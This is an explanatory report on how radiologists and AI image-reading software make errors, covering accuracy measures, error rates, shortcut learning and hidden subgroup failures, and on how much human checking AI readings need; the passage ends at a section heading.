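# Errors in human and AI readings of medical images, and how much review AI readings need

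## How a scan is read and where AI enters

Radiology is the branch of medicine that makes and interprets images of the inside of the body, including X-rays, mammograms (X-rays of the breast), ultrasound, computed tomography (CT, which builds cross-sections from many X-ray views) and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). Radiologists, the doctors who interpret these images, write a report on each examination, which the doctor who ordered the examination relies on to decide what to do next. Many radiologists now work with artificial intelligence (AI) software that processes the same images. An AI reading is the software's output for one examination, which may be a flag, a mark on the image, a risk score or a draft report.

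Radiologists and software both make mistakes, often on different patients. A false negative is a miss of disease that is present, and a false positive is a report of disease that is absent. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist who directs Stanford University's centre for AI in medical imaging, gave Knowable Magazine a hypothetical case in which software detects 95% of the nodules (small spots that may be early cancers) on chest CT and radiologists detect 90%. The radiologist would still find some of the 5% that the software missed. If the two sets of misses were unrelated, the pair would overlook only one nodule in 200 (10% of 5%). To achieve this, the radiologist must keep every correct mark and also find nodules that the software left unmarked, but nothing on the screen shows which marks are correct. A radiologist who signs a report therefore has to know when they, a colleague or the software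 are likely to be wrong. This report examines how well radiologists can know this, and how much checking AI readings need as a result.

### From request to signed report

A man who has coughed for six weeks sees his general practitioner, who requests a chest X-ray and gives the reason. A radiographer, who operates the machine, takes the image and sends it to the hospital's digital archive, and the examination joins the worklist, the queue of studies awaiting a radiologist. The radiologist opens the image beside the request and any earlier X-rays, searches it, decides which shadows are abnormal and which of those matter, and dictates a report. The report usually lists the findings and gives a short impression that answers the practitioner's question. The radiologist corrects and signs the report, which then goes to the practitioner. The image may not be viewed again unless the cough persists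 or a later scan prompts a comparison.

Hospitals handle most examinations by single reading, in which one radiologist's judgement stands. Most European breast screening programmes instead use double reading, in which two readers assess each woman's mammograms. If both see nothing suspicious, she waits for her next routine screen. If they disagree, the case usually goes to arbitration, a further human review in which a third reader or a small panel decides whether to recall her for further tests. Double reading gives each cancer a second chance of detection but doubles the reading time.

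Much of the interest in AI comes from a shortage of radiologists to read scans. In the UK, the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* puts the shortfall of consultant radiologists at 32%, or about 2,300 full-time doctors. Over the past five years, the number of complex scans grew by 5.9% a year, while the workforce that interprets them grew by 3.9% a year.

### The four uses of AI

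Software has assisted radiologists for about 30 years. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement from five radiological societies, contrasts older computer-aided detection programs with current deep-learning systems. Engineers built the older programs around features they specified by hand, such as the shape, size or texture of a lesion. A deep-learning system derives its own features from large sets of example images. It can pick up patterns that no engineer thought to specify, but a radiologist who doubts one of its marks usually cannot find out what produced it.

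AI software can be used at almost any step of imaging. *Navigating the AI revolution* lists order entry, scheduling, the choice of scanner, the imaging protocol, diagnosis and reporting. Four uses directly affect whether a patient's disease is reported, and they differ greatly in how much the radiologist has to check.

The lightest use of AI is triage, which means ordering the worklist. Software processes each scan as it arrives and moves suspected emergencies, such as bleeding in the brain, up the queue. The radiologist may also get a notification but still reads the whole scan as before, so only the timing changes. A false positive makes other patients wait a little longer, while a false negative leaves a patient with a bleed at an ordinary place in the queue. The absence of a flag may also make the radiologist less suspicious of that scan.

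When software marks findings, the radiologist sees outlines, coloured patches or scores laid over the image. In concurrent reading, the marks are visible from the start. In second-reader mode, the radiologist forms an opinion before revealing them. In first-reader mode, the software reads the image first and the radiologist starts from its marks. In every mode, the radiologist has to judge whether each mark is correct and also search the rest of the image. The search is easy to neglect because an image without marks seems to have nothing wrong in it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence, can lead to errors in either task. Brady and colleagues warn that this bias may grow when a radiologist is tired or staff are short.

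In independent reading, the software's result counts as a reader's. A breast screening programme, for example, can let AI replace one of its two human readers. If the remaining radiologist and the software disagree, the case goes to arbitration, where a human reviewer may see the software's marks beside the radiologist's opinion. If they both clear a woman, no second person reads her mammograms. A programme could also let software clear the lowest-scoring examinations alone. No radiologist would see those examinations, so a missed cancer would be found only through a later audit or when the patient became ill. Law and professional rules limit where hospitals may do this.

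Software can also draft the report. A vision-language model, an AI model that takes images and text and produces text, writes the findings, and the radiologist starts from that draft instead of a blank page. The radiologist needs to check each statement against the image and search the image for anything the draft omits. A mark on a scan shows the radiologist where to look, but a sentence such as "the lungs are clear" covers both lungs and gives no location. Checking a draft properly therefore requires most of the searching the radiologist would have done without it.

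### Measuring a reader's accuracy

The same few measures apply to any reader, whether a radiologist or an AI program. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom a reader correctly identifies. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom a reader correctly clears. Prevalence is the share of examined patients who have the disease. Positive predictive value is the share of a reader's positive calls that are correct, the number a radiologist most needs when a program flags a scan.

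Suppose that software with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity processes the scans of 10,000 patients, of whom 1% have the disease.

| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags the scan | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| Software does not flag it | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,080 alarms, 90 are right: a positive predictive value of about 8%. Nothing has gone wrong with the software. Healthy patients outnumber sick ones by 99 to 1, so a small error rate among the healthy swamps a high success rate among the sick. In general,

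positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)].

If a hospital moves the same software to a clinic where 10% of patients have the disease, and sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the software produces 900 true and 900 false alarms per 10,000 patients, so half of its flags are now right. Sensitivity and specificity may change, though, because a different clinic sends different patients and uses different scanners. A radiologist who learned how far to trust a flag in one setting therefore has to relearn it in the other.

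The table also shows why both kinds of AI error are hard to catch. A radiologist who dismissed every flag would be right 11 times out of 12 but would reject all 90 correct detections. Only one in every 892 unflagged scans is a miss, so someone rechecking them would spend nearly all their time on scans the AI had read correctly.

Most such systems calculate a score for each examination and flag it if the score is above a threshold. Whoever sets the threshold chooses the balance between misses and false alarms. The next table applies three thresholds to the same 10,000 patients. The 90% row repeats the example above, and the other two rows use invented but plausible figures.

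| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cases missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 97% | 75% | 3 | 2,475 | 4% |
| Middle | 90% | 90% | 10 | 990 | 8% |
| High | 75% | 97% | 25 | 297 | 20% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle finds 15 more cases but adds 693 false alarms, or about 46 for each extra case. Lowering it from middle to low finds another seven cases, with about 212 more false alarms for each. The right setting depends on how the AI is used. A department triaging brain bleeds may accept many false alarms, since each one requires only a glance at a scan that someone has to read anyway. In screening, each false alarm that survives human review means a recall, more tests and worry for the woman.

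All of these figures depend on the reference standard, which is what researchers treat as the truth. A biopsy gives a firm answer, but doctors do not biopsy people who look healthy, so researchers check negative readings by waiting to see whether cancer is diagnosed later. Screening programmes track interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due. Some interval cancers were visible on the earlier mammogram, while others grew afterwards and could not have been caught. Where follow-up is impractical, researchers ask a panel of expert radiologists, who can make the same mistakes as the readers they are judging. If the panel overlooks a faint tumour that the software flagged, researchers count the software's correct finding as a false positive.

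### How many systems exist and who uses them

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices for sale, publishes a running list of those that use AI, the *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List*. Knowable Magazine put the total at about 1,400 in early 2026, with three-quarters of them for radiology. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 in September, including 1,230 (76%) for radiology. A consultancy's guide, IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), gives the same total and dates the most recent decision on the list to 29 June. By Mesko's count, the FDA authorised six AI devices in 2015 and 335 in 2025. Totals for the same date vary a little between sources, partly because the FDA adds some devices only in a later update, after it has published summaries of its decisions.

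The list is a poor guide to how many AI readings radiologists meet, partly because it includes software that does not look for disease. Carey, in *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*, reported that the largest product category among 211 newly listed devices was software for processing and managing images, with 58 entries. The list also omits the generative AI and large language models used for most report drafting. According to Mesko, the FDA had authorised no device that uses either as of September 2026. Authorisation also shows little about whether a device benefits patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and journals for every device on the market by early December 2025. He could link 34 of them to a registered prospective trial, and three to a study of outcomes such as death,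 illness or readmission to hospital. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, a 2026 review, adds that most research tests the algorithm without the radiologist who will work with it.

The best figures on actual use of AI come from the UK, because every clinical director of a radiology department answered the Royal College of Radiologists' census. *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*, the college's statement on the results, reports that 75% of departments used AI in 2025, up from 69% a year earlier. Some 58% used it to help identify features on scans and 11% to draft reports, though the 11% may include programs that process only dictated text, not the image. A department counts as a user even if one radiologist runs one tool on one type of scan, so the share of all UK examinations that receive an AI reading is probably far below 75%.

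Figures from elsewhere come from narrower groups. AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice* reported that about 47% of 215 Society of Breast Imaging members who answered a survey had implemented AI for detecting breast cancer. People interested in AI may be more likely to answer such a survey. Antonopoulos reported in the Radiological Society of North America's *Daily Bulletin* that 91% of radiologists in one network of 20 centres had used AI tools, and that the time to complete a report fell by 16% for knee MRI and 33% for X-rays of injuries.

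Most UK departments have not seen savings of that kind. Among those that use AI to help interpret images, nearly three-quarters told the Royal College that it had no effect on their workload. One reason, according to Langlotz in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), is that detection and triage software can slow radiologists down, because they have to check every detection to find the false ones. At 1% prevalence and the accuracy in the worked example, there are 11 false alarms for every real case.

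## How radiologists make mistakes

The radiologists who check AI detections also make errors, and any estimate of how many depends on the reference standard. Occasionally, surgery or an autopsy shows whether a reading was correct. More often, Bruno (2017) explains in *256 Shades of gray*, a group of peers decides once the patient's outcome is known, and a report counts as an error if it departs substantially from their consensus. In *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, Brady (2016) prefers to call many of these cases discrepancies, since two careful radiologists can reasonably differ over the same image.

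### Missing, misjudging and miscommunicating

In a perceptual error, the radiologist fails to see an abnormality that is visible on the image. Bruno describes a skilled specialist who twice missed a swallowed coin on a chest X-ray. In a cognitive error, the radiologist sees the abnormality but misjudges it, for instance by mistaking a bowel tumour for Crohn's disease because the request form suggested Crohn's. In a communication error, the radiologist reads the image correctly, but the referring doctor misunderstands the report or never receives it.

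Brady puts perceptual errors at 60–80% of the total and cognitive errors at 20–40%. The most detailed breakdown he cites comes from Kim and Mansfield (2014), who classified 1,269 errors from problem case conferences at a US Army medical centre over eight years. The main categories were:

| Type of error | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Radiologist did not report a visible abnormality, for no identifiable reason | 42% |
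| Radiologist stopped looking after a first finding | 22% |
| Radiologist saw the abnormality but gave the wrong cause | 9% |
| Abnormality lay outside the area of interest | 7% |
| Radiologist relied on an earlier report | 6% |
| Radiologist did not consult earlier images | 5% |
| Clinical history was wrong or incomplete | 2% |
| Correct report did not reach the referring doctor | 0.08% |

*Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* (Waite, Grigorian and colleagues, 2019) classifies about 84% of radiologists' errors as missed findings. Half of these missed findings had a likely cause.

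The way hospitals collect errors affects these shares. Kim and Mansfield started from examinations with a delayed diagnosis, which favours misses because a false alarm that leads to a needless biopsy doesn't delay a diagnosis. The 0.08% for communication is a single case, and many lost reports are unlikely to come up at a conference built around images. Insurers see more communication failures. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade magazine, reports that failures to communicate important findings bring the second-highest average payments in malpractice cases, after diagnostic errors. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) describes cognitive errors as the largest group, at up to 74% in some types of imaging, but in most series they are not the largest.

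Errors of seeing and errors of judgement are also harder to tell apart than the percentages suggest. Eye-tracking researchers divide misses into three types, described by Waite and colleagues. In a search error, the radiologist's gaze never lands on the abnormality. In a recognition error, it lands there for less than the roughly half a second to a second needed to take in the features. In a decision error, the radiologist looks for long enough but dismisses the abnormality. Hospitals do not track eyes during routine work, so all three types are usually classed as perceptual errors, even when the radiologist looked at the tumour and judged it harmless.

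### Where the 3–5% and the 40 million come from

Radiologists commonly put their error rate in daily work at 3–5%. DI Europe's *Radiology errors in focus* (2026), a report from that year's European Congress of Radiology, gives the same range. Brady takes the figure from Leonard Berlin, an American radiologist who wrote extensively on error and malpractice. Berlin's evidence for everyday practice comes largely from three American studies. Siegle and colleagues (1998) found a mean error rate of 4.4% in readings at six community hospitals. Soffa and colleagues (2004) found a rate of 3.48% among 26 radiologists who read 6,703 cases. *RADPEER quality assurance program* (Borgstede, Lewis and colleagues, 2004) reported 3–3.5% across more than 20,000 examinations.

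All three studies, which have "disagreement" in their titles, measured how often a second radiologist disagreed with the first, not how often the first was wrong about the patient. A reading therefore counted as correct if both radiologists overlooked a tumour, and as an error if the second wrongly overruled the first.

The figure of 40 million errors a year is an estimate that Brady takes from *Understanding and Confronting Our Mistakes* (2015), which multiplies one billion examinations worldwide by an error rate of 4%. The estimate applies a rate from American practices to every country and every type of scan, and it includes examinations that radiologists do not interpret. Conti and colleagues still repeated the total in 2026.

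Most of these errors do little harm. An abstract from the 2024 meeting of the American Roentgen Ray Society (ARRS) estimates that an average radiologist makes about 600 errors a year, about 10 of them serious. The estimate of serious errors is based on a peer review programme that found them in 0.07% of studies, and such programmes probably miss many.

### Why the rate is higher on abnormal scans

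Henry Garland, a Californian radiologist who began publishing on reading errors in 1949, showed that the error rate depends greatly on whether errors are divided by all the X-rays read or only by those that show disease. Suppose that 10 of 100 X-rays show disease, and a radiologist misses three of the 10 and wrongly reports disease on two of the other 90. The radiologist has made five errors in 100 readings, or 5%, but has missed 30% of the X-rays that show disease. In the terms used for AI systems, the radiologist's sensitivity is 70% and specificity is about 98%.

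The overall error rate looks even better when the disease is rare. If only 10 patients in 1,000 had the disease, the same radiologist would miss three of them and raise about 22 false alarms, an error rate of 2.5%. Someone who reported every scan as normal would have an error rate of just 1% but would find no disease.

Garland found an error rate of about 33% on abnormal films, and Waite and colleagues see no improvement in the seventy years since. Rates near 30% come mostly from sets of abnormal images that researchers selected, so they don't measure the share of ordinary reports that are wrong. They are more relevant to patients who are ill. In one study Brady lists, Quekel and colleagues (1999) found that radiologists had missed 19% of a group of lung cancers on chest X-rays. The typical missed tumour was 16 mm across, and the median delay in diagnosis was 472 days.

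Radiologists are also inconsistent. Brady describes a 2010 study at Massachusetts General Hospital in which three experienced radiologists reread 60 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis without seeing the original reports. They had major disagreements with their colleagues' readings in 26% of cases and with their own earlier readings in 32%.

### Why radiologists miss visible disease

A radiologist who has found one abnormality may stop looking for others, which is called satisfaction of search. In an example from Brady, a radiologist reported that a kidney cancer had spread to the lungs and nearby lymph nodes but missed another deposit in the pancreas. In a study of bone X-rays described by Bruno, Ashman and colleagues found that readers detected the first abnormality about 78% of the time, but the second and third about 40% of the time each. Part of that drop may be because the later abnormalities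 were harder to see, since readers tend to find the most obvious one first. Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues did not find the effect in a later study, and Bruno suggests that earlier work may have overestimated it. The same doubt applies to Kim and Mansfield's 22%, because a case review can show that a radiologist missed a second finding but not why.

Radiologists who are concentrating on one task can also miss something unrelated to it, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In the best-known demonstration in radiology, researchers at the Harvard Visual Attention Lab asked 24 experienced radiologists to search five chest CT scans for lung nodules, which appear as bright spots. Each scan had 100 to 500 images and about ten nodules. The last scan also contained a dark picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, which faded in and out over five images. Twenty of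 the 24 radiologists (83%) did not report it. Eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it.

The gorilla was not a disease, so these radiologists had no reason to look for it. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) ran a similar test with fingerprints and found that professional analysts missed a large gorilla more often than novices did. They attributed this to expertise, because analysts learn to filter out whatever is irrelevant to the match. The same filtering makes radiologists fast and accurate on the expected disease but may make them more likely to miss an unexpected one.

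Evidence from real disease is less clear. Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, reviewed 14 articles and concluded that most did not clearly separate inattentional blindness from other causes of a miss. They also describe a study by Garg and colleagues of MRI scans from 60 patients with known lesions. Radiologists doing a routine read missed the lesions in 21 patients. Two radiologists who knew which type of lesion to look for found at least one in an average of 55.5 patients. Whatever the cause of the misses, what radiologists are looking for affects what they find. Berlin told Radiology Business, in *Q&A with Leonard Berlin, MD*, that radiologists also tend to look less closely at the first and last slices of a CT series.

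Radiologists are more likely to miss an abnormality when it is rare, even if they know exactly what to look for. Hults and colleagues cite work by Wolfe and colleagues and by Mitroff and Biggs showing that people tend to miss rare targets. A likely reason is that almost every doubtful shadow in a mostly healthy population turns out to be harmless, so readers learn to dismiss doubtful shadows. In breast screening, fewer than one woman in 100 has cancer, so a radiologist may miss a larger share of cancers there than in an experiment where half the mammograms show one.

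Tired radiologists make more mistakes, especially if they are inexperienced. Krupinski and colleagues tested radiologists on 60 bone examinations before and after a day's work. By the end of the day, the radiologists focused less well and detected fewer fractures, and trainees declined more than qualified radiologists. Waite and colleagues report that only the trainees got worse on lung nodules. Ruutiainen and colleagues, cited in *Errors in Radiology* (2024), compared trainees' overnight reports with the final versions by senior staff. They found that 29% of the major discrepancies arose in the last two hours of 12-hour shifts. If the trainees' workload was steady, they made such errors about twice as often per hour as earlier in the night.

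Brady cites evidence that errors on body CT rise substantially once a radiologist reads more than 20 cases a day. But he also reports that in studies of changes to working conditions, such as adjusted hours, less pressure for speed and fewer interruptions, the changes had a negligible effect on errors.

A missed abnormality can also persist from one report to the next. Radiologists often read the previous report before or while examining a new scan, and may adopt its conclusion. Kim and Mansfield attributed 6% of errors to this habit, called satisfaction of report. Bruno notes that they also saw errors of every kind recur on later examinations of the same patient, whether the same radiologist or a different one read them. Radiologists still need the earlier images, since failure to consult them accounted for another 5% of errors. *Errors in Radiology* recommends that radiologists compare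 the old images but read the old report only after reaching their own conclusion. An AI mark or draft is another opinion they could adopt too early.

### How errors come to light

Bruno infers from the gap between two rough estimates for the United States that the great majority of radiologists' errors go unnoticed or cause no harm. Radiology accounts for about 4.7% of the harmful medical errors that Pennsylvania hospitals report. If it accounts for the same share of the country's estimated 12 million diagnostic errors a year, each of the 30,000 US radiologists makes about 19 a year. If radiologists instead err on 4% of 500 million examinations, each makes nearly 700. The two estimates count different things, so the gap does not measure the share of errors that are detected.

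A second reading is the most direct check for radiologists' mistakes. In a 2007 study that Brady cites, specialist neuroradiologists reread brain and spine scans that general radiologists had reported, and found major discrepancies in 13% and minor ones in 21%. But two radiologists with similar training are likely to miss some of the same faint tumours, unlike Langlotz's hypothetical pair, whose misses were unrelated. Few scans outside screening get a second reading, although a hospital can run AI on them after the radiologist has reported.

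In peer review, radiologists check a sample of reports from routine work. In RADPEER, the American College of Radiology's programme, a radiologist rereads an earlier examination and scores the original report from 1 (agreement) to 4 (the most serious disagreement). Reviewers in such programmes typically agree with at least 97% of reports. The Massachusetts radiologists, who could not see the original reports, had major disagreements with about a quarter of their colleagues' readings. Abdominal CT is harder to read than most examinations, but the difference in method also helps explain the gap. PSQH's *Radiology*, a critique in a patient-safety magazine, argues that RADPEER substantially underestimates errors because it has no statistically valid sampling and reviewers know whose report they are judging.

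The scores are also unreliable. In *Interrater agreement in the evaluation of discrepant imaging findings* (Bender et al., 2012), 21 specialists reviewed 25 cases that their hospital had already recorded as discrepant. The specialists' agreement had a kappa of 0.11, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In 20 of the 25 cases, they did not agree that there was a discrepancy.

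Radiologists review known errors together at discrepancy meetings. Brady values these meetings for learning but warns against using them to score individuals, because that leads people to hide errors. The meetings are a poor way to estimate how often errors happen, because they only include errors that someone noticed and was willing to submit. Striking misses also make better teaching cases than routine false alarms, which may be another reason why most errors in the published series are misses.

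Later scans reveal some of the remaining errors. A radiologist who finds a tumour on a new scan may look at the old one and see that it was already there. This works only if the patient returns and the disease has grown. It seldom reveals false positives, which a biopsy or further tests are more likely to catch.

Judging a reading after the diagnosis is known also invites hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to believe they would have predicted it. Harvey and colleagues (1993), whose study Brady summarises, re-examined earlier mammograms of women whose breast cancer was found on a later one. Reviewers who did not know about the later cancer identified signs of it on 41% of the earlier mammograms. When they knew what the later images showed, the figure rose to 75%. A hospital that judged the original radiologists by the second figure would blame them for many cancers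 that other radiologists would also have missed under the same conditions. A fairer review mixes the old mammogram with ordinary ones and gives them to radiologists who do not know which patient later had cancer.

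## How systems that detect findings fail

Detection software makes some mistakes that a radiologist would rarely make, although it does not get tired or stop searching after the first abnormality. It follows the same steps in the same order for every examination, and each step can go wrong. It selects the images it needs, converts them to a standard format and passes them through a neural network, a large set of calculations that developers have adjusted on example images until the output matches the known diagnoses. The software then compares the network's score with a threshold and shows any finding as a flag or mark on the radiologist's screen.

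### Selecting and preparing the images

Software relies on labels in the hospital's archive to select the right images, and those labels can be wrong. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found inconsistent labels on frontal and side chest X-rays at two US hospital systems. They trained a separate network to sort the views, and it misclassified three of 190 test images from one system. At that rate, a department that takes 200 chest X-rays a day would send its software the wrong view, or withhold the right one, about three times a day.

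Some examinations never get an AI reading. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a Google system that requires exactly the four standard mammography views and rejects examinations of women with breast implants. When the team ran it at working clinics, they excluded 1,612 of 10,878 examinations (15%) for these and other reasons, such as invalid files. A service that used this software as its second reader would still need a human second reader for the examinations it cannot process. For software that looks for bleeding in the brain, *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* (2025), a meta-analysis, reports technical failure rates of 1.9–5.2%, depending on the product. A failure is most dangerous if the worklist shows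 it the same way as a scan on which the software found nothing.

Software may also ignore images that a radiologist would use. In *Navigating the Spectrum* (2024), Kromrey, Steiner and colleagues ran the commercial product InferRead DR Chest on the X-rays of 1,506 patients at a German hospital. Every patient had a frontal and a side view, but the software relied mainly on the frontal one. Small amounts of fluid around the lungs show best from the side, and the software missed about 143 of the 310 cases of fluid (46%) that radiologists identified. It often missed spinal fractures for the same reason. In *External Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Triaging System for Chest X-Rays* (2025), radiologists who reviewed another product's misses also noted findings visible only on the side view.

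Google's system scores only the current mammograms, while a radiologist can also check whether a suspicious spot has changed since the last screen. In *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence*, Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026) studied 120 Norwegian mammograms that two AI models had placed in their top 5% for risk. None of the women developed cancer in up to six years of follow-up. Two radiologists reviewed half of the mammograms beside earlier ones and judged 93% normal, compared with 58% of the half they reviewed without earlier images. The radiologists knew that none of the women had cancer, which probably raised both figures, but the gap suggests that radiologists can dismiss many AI false positives by checking an earlier mammogram.

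Preparing an image can remove detail or change its appearance. Zech and colleagues shrank each X-ray to 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for research networks at the time. The detectors at Kromrey's hospital record about 2,900 × 2,456 pixels. Shrinking those images to the same size would replace about 140 pixels with one, which could erase a fine fracture line. Zech's team also found that one emergency department stored its X-rays with the colours inverted, so that air looked white. They noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand, after a network had learned to tell that department's X-rays from the wards' with 100% accuracy.

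### Learned shortcuts

Training teaches a network to use any pattern that predicts the diagnosis in the example images, including patterns unrelated to disease, which researchers call shortcuts. Zech and colleagues showed how much a network can gain from a shortcut, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three sources. Pneumonia appeared in 34% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and in about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and an Indiana network.

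The team measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen image with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images reached 0.931 on new images from those two sources but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without looking at the lungs, gave 0.861.

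A network that the team trained to identify which hospital an image came from was right for more than 99.9% of Mount Sinai and NIH images. It made particular use of the metal marker that radiographers place in the corner to show left or right, but most other parts of the image were also enough to identify the hospital.

To check that the difference in pneumonia rates was the cause, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Pneumonia affected 5% of patients in every set, and the sets differed only in how those cases were divided between the hospitals.

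| Pneumonia rate in training images | AUC on new images from the same hospitals | AUC on Indiana images |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both hospitals | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% at Mount Sinai, 1% at NIH | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more useful the shortcut was, the better the network scored on images from the hospitals that supplied its training data. Its results on the Indiana X-rays did not improve as the shortcut became more useful, though these results are less precise because only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia.

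A more extreme case arose during the COVID-19 pandemic, when many developers took their X-rays of infected patients from one collection and those of uninfected patients from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt models in this way and found that they lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. The team then altered images to see what the models were using. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose when they pasted in a side marker typical of the infected collection, or when they moved the collarbones to the top edge of the picture.

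Testing at another hospital is the usual way to expose a shortcut, but some shortcuts also work at the new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that differences in patient positioning carried over from one set of hospitals to the other. Zech and colleagues give the example of portable X-ray machines, which staff use for patients too ill to leave the ward. A model that associated portable images with pneumonia could score well at many hospitals while adding little to what staff already knew.

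These were research models, and developers have since trained products on more varied images. Kromrey and colleagues still list shortcuts as the most important cause of wrong diagnoses by AI, though they did not test InferRead for them.

### Hidden subgroups

A system can have good average accuracy and still do badly on one type of case. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a network trained to detect pneumothorax, air that has leaked into the space around a lung. Doctors treat a serious pneumothorax by inserting a chest drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray. In the test images, 80% of the patients with a pneumothorax already had a drain. The network's overall AUC was 0.87, but it was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without one, whose condition was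 still untreated and could kill them.

A large subgroup hides a small one because overall sensitivity is a weighted average:

overall sensitivity = (share of cases in subgroup A × sensitivity in A) + (share in subgroup B × sensitivity in B).

High overall sensitivity can hide poor detection in a subgroup of patients. If 80% of cases fall in one subgroup, software that detects 95% of those cases and 60% of the others has an overall sensitivity of 88%, which may look good enough to buy. The same problem occurs in very accurate systems. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested a hip fracture network that detected 98.1% of 643 fractures, but its sensitivity was 91.1% for one type of fracture through the neck of the thigh bone. That type made up 13% of the fractures but, on these figures, about seven of the 12 misses.

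A hospital can look for subgroups on which a system performs poorly by asking a radiologist to label the test images by subtype in advance, but this finds only the subtypes the radiologist thinks of. Oakden-Rayner's team found the chest drain problem by looking for a pattern in the network's errors. They also tried software that grouped images by how the network represented them internally. Among pneumothorax images, drains were present in 84% of a group with few errors, compared with 17% of a group with many. The software did not usefully separate the subgroups in a set of bone X-rays.

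More recent work looks at failures that hospital records cannot reveal. Developers usually compare accuracy by age, sex or scanner because those details are recorded, but *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that the recorded categories often do not match the groups of images on which a system fails. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) adds that accuracy can also fall because of properties of the image signal that nobody records. Grouping images by their representation in the network may not expose these failures, because training pushes the network to discard this kind of variation.

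### Typical false positives and misses

On chest X-rays, software often mistakes normal anatomy or medical equipment for disease. InferRead reported nodules, fractures or pneumonia about 940 times in Kromrey's study, and radiologists confirmed only about a third of these findings. The software mistook nipple shadows, catheters and blood vessels seen end-on for nodules, the edges of the shoulder joint and shoulder blade for fractures, and dense breast tissue in younger patients for pneumonia. It also missed early pneumonia and pneumonia hidden behind the heart.

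The true figures may differ somewhat. Two chest specialists, who knew what the software had found, re-examined only the cases in which it disagreed with the original report, so they did not count findings that both had missed. Some of the software's extra findings were also real, particularly fractures that radiologists had overlooked while concentrating on the lungs.

Software can miss a finding and still flag the examination as abnormal. In the external validation of a chest X-ray triage product, the software missed 38 opacities (areas that look whiter than they should) but flagged 25 of the examinations containing them as abnormal. A radiologist using it for triage would have received the right alert for most of these examinations, but one using it to mark findings would have had to find the opacities without help.

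On mammograms, the most common false positives are calcifications, specks of calcium that are frequent in healthy breasts but can also be an early sign of cancer. In Martiniussen's study, calcifications alone accounted for 72% of one model's false positives and 68% of the other's, but only 25% of the cancers that both models scored highly. Lumps with spiky edges accounted for 29% of those cancers and none of the false positives. The study included only false positives that both screening radiologists had originally judged normal, so it leaves out the harder ones that had also worried a radiologist. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) found a more even split among 304 false marks, with 35% on fine calcifications and 33% on patches of denser tissue.

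*Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* (2025) found that networks reading mammograms were more likely to miss architectural distortion, in which a tumour pulls the surrounding tissue out of shape without forming an obvious lump. Breast density affected false positives but had no significant link with misses.

On images of bones, software mistakes other lines and irregularities for fractures. A model for children's hips, tested in *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning* (2026), marked growth plates, the bands of cartilage where a child's bones lengthen, as fractures. *Multicenter, Multinational, and Multivendor Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Application* (2026) reports 14 false positives and 15 missed fractures for a product that checks CT scans of the neck. Wear and thinning of the bone caused six of the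 false positives, old fractures three, and artefacts such as blurring from patient movement three. Seven of the missed fractures were on scans the first two radiologists had disagreed about, but they had agreed about the scans for the other eight.

*Diagnostic Accuracy of a Multi-Target Artificial Intelligence Service* (2025) graded the errors of a service that looks for 16 kinds of abnormality on CT of the chest and abdomen. All 20 major errors were missed findings, eight of them in the liver. The 91 intermediate errors were mostly false positives, such as normal lymph nodes reported as enlarged. Of the 266 minor errors, 70 were missed cysts less than 5 mm across. A radiologist checking this service would spend most of the time correcting unimportant mistakes, and would have to search the unmarked parts of the scan to find the most serious ones.

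### From score to screen

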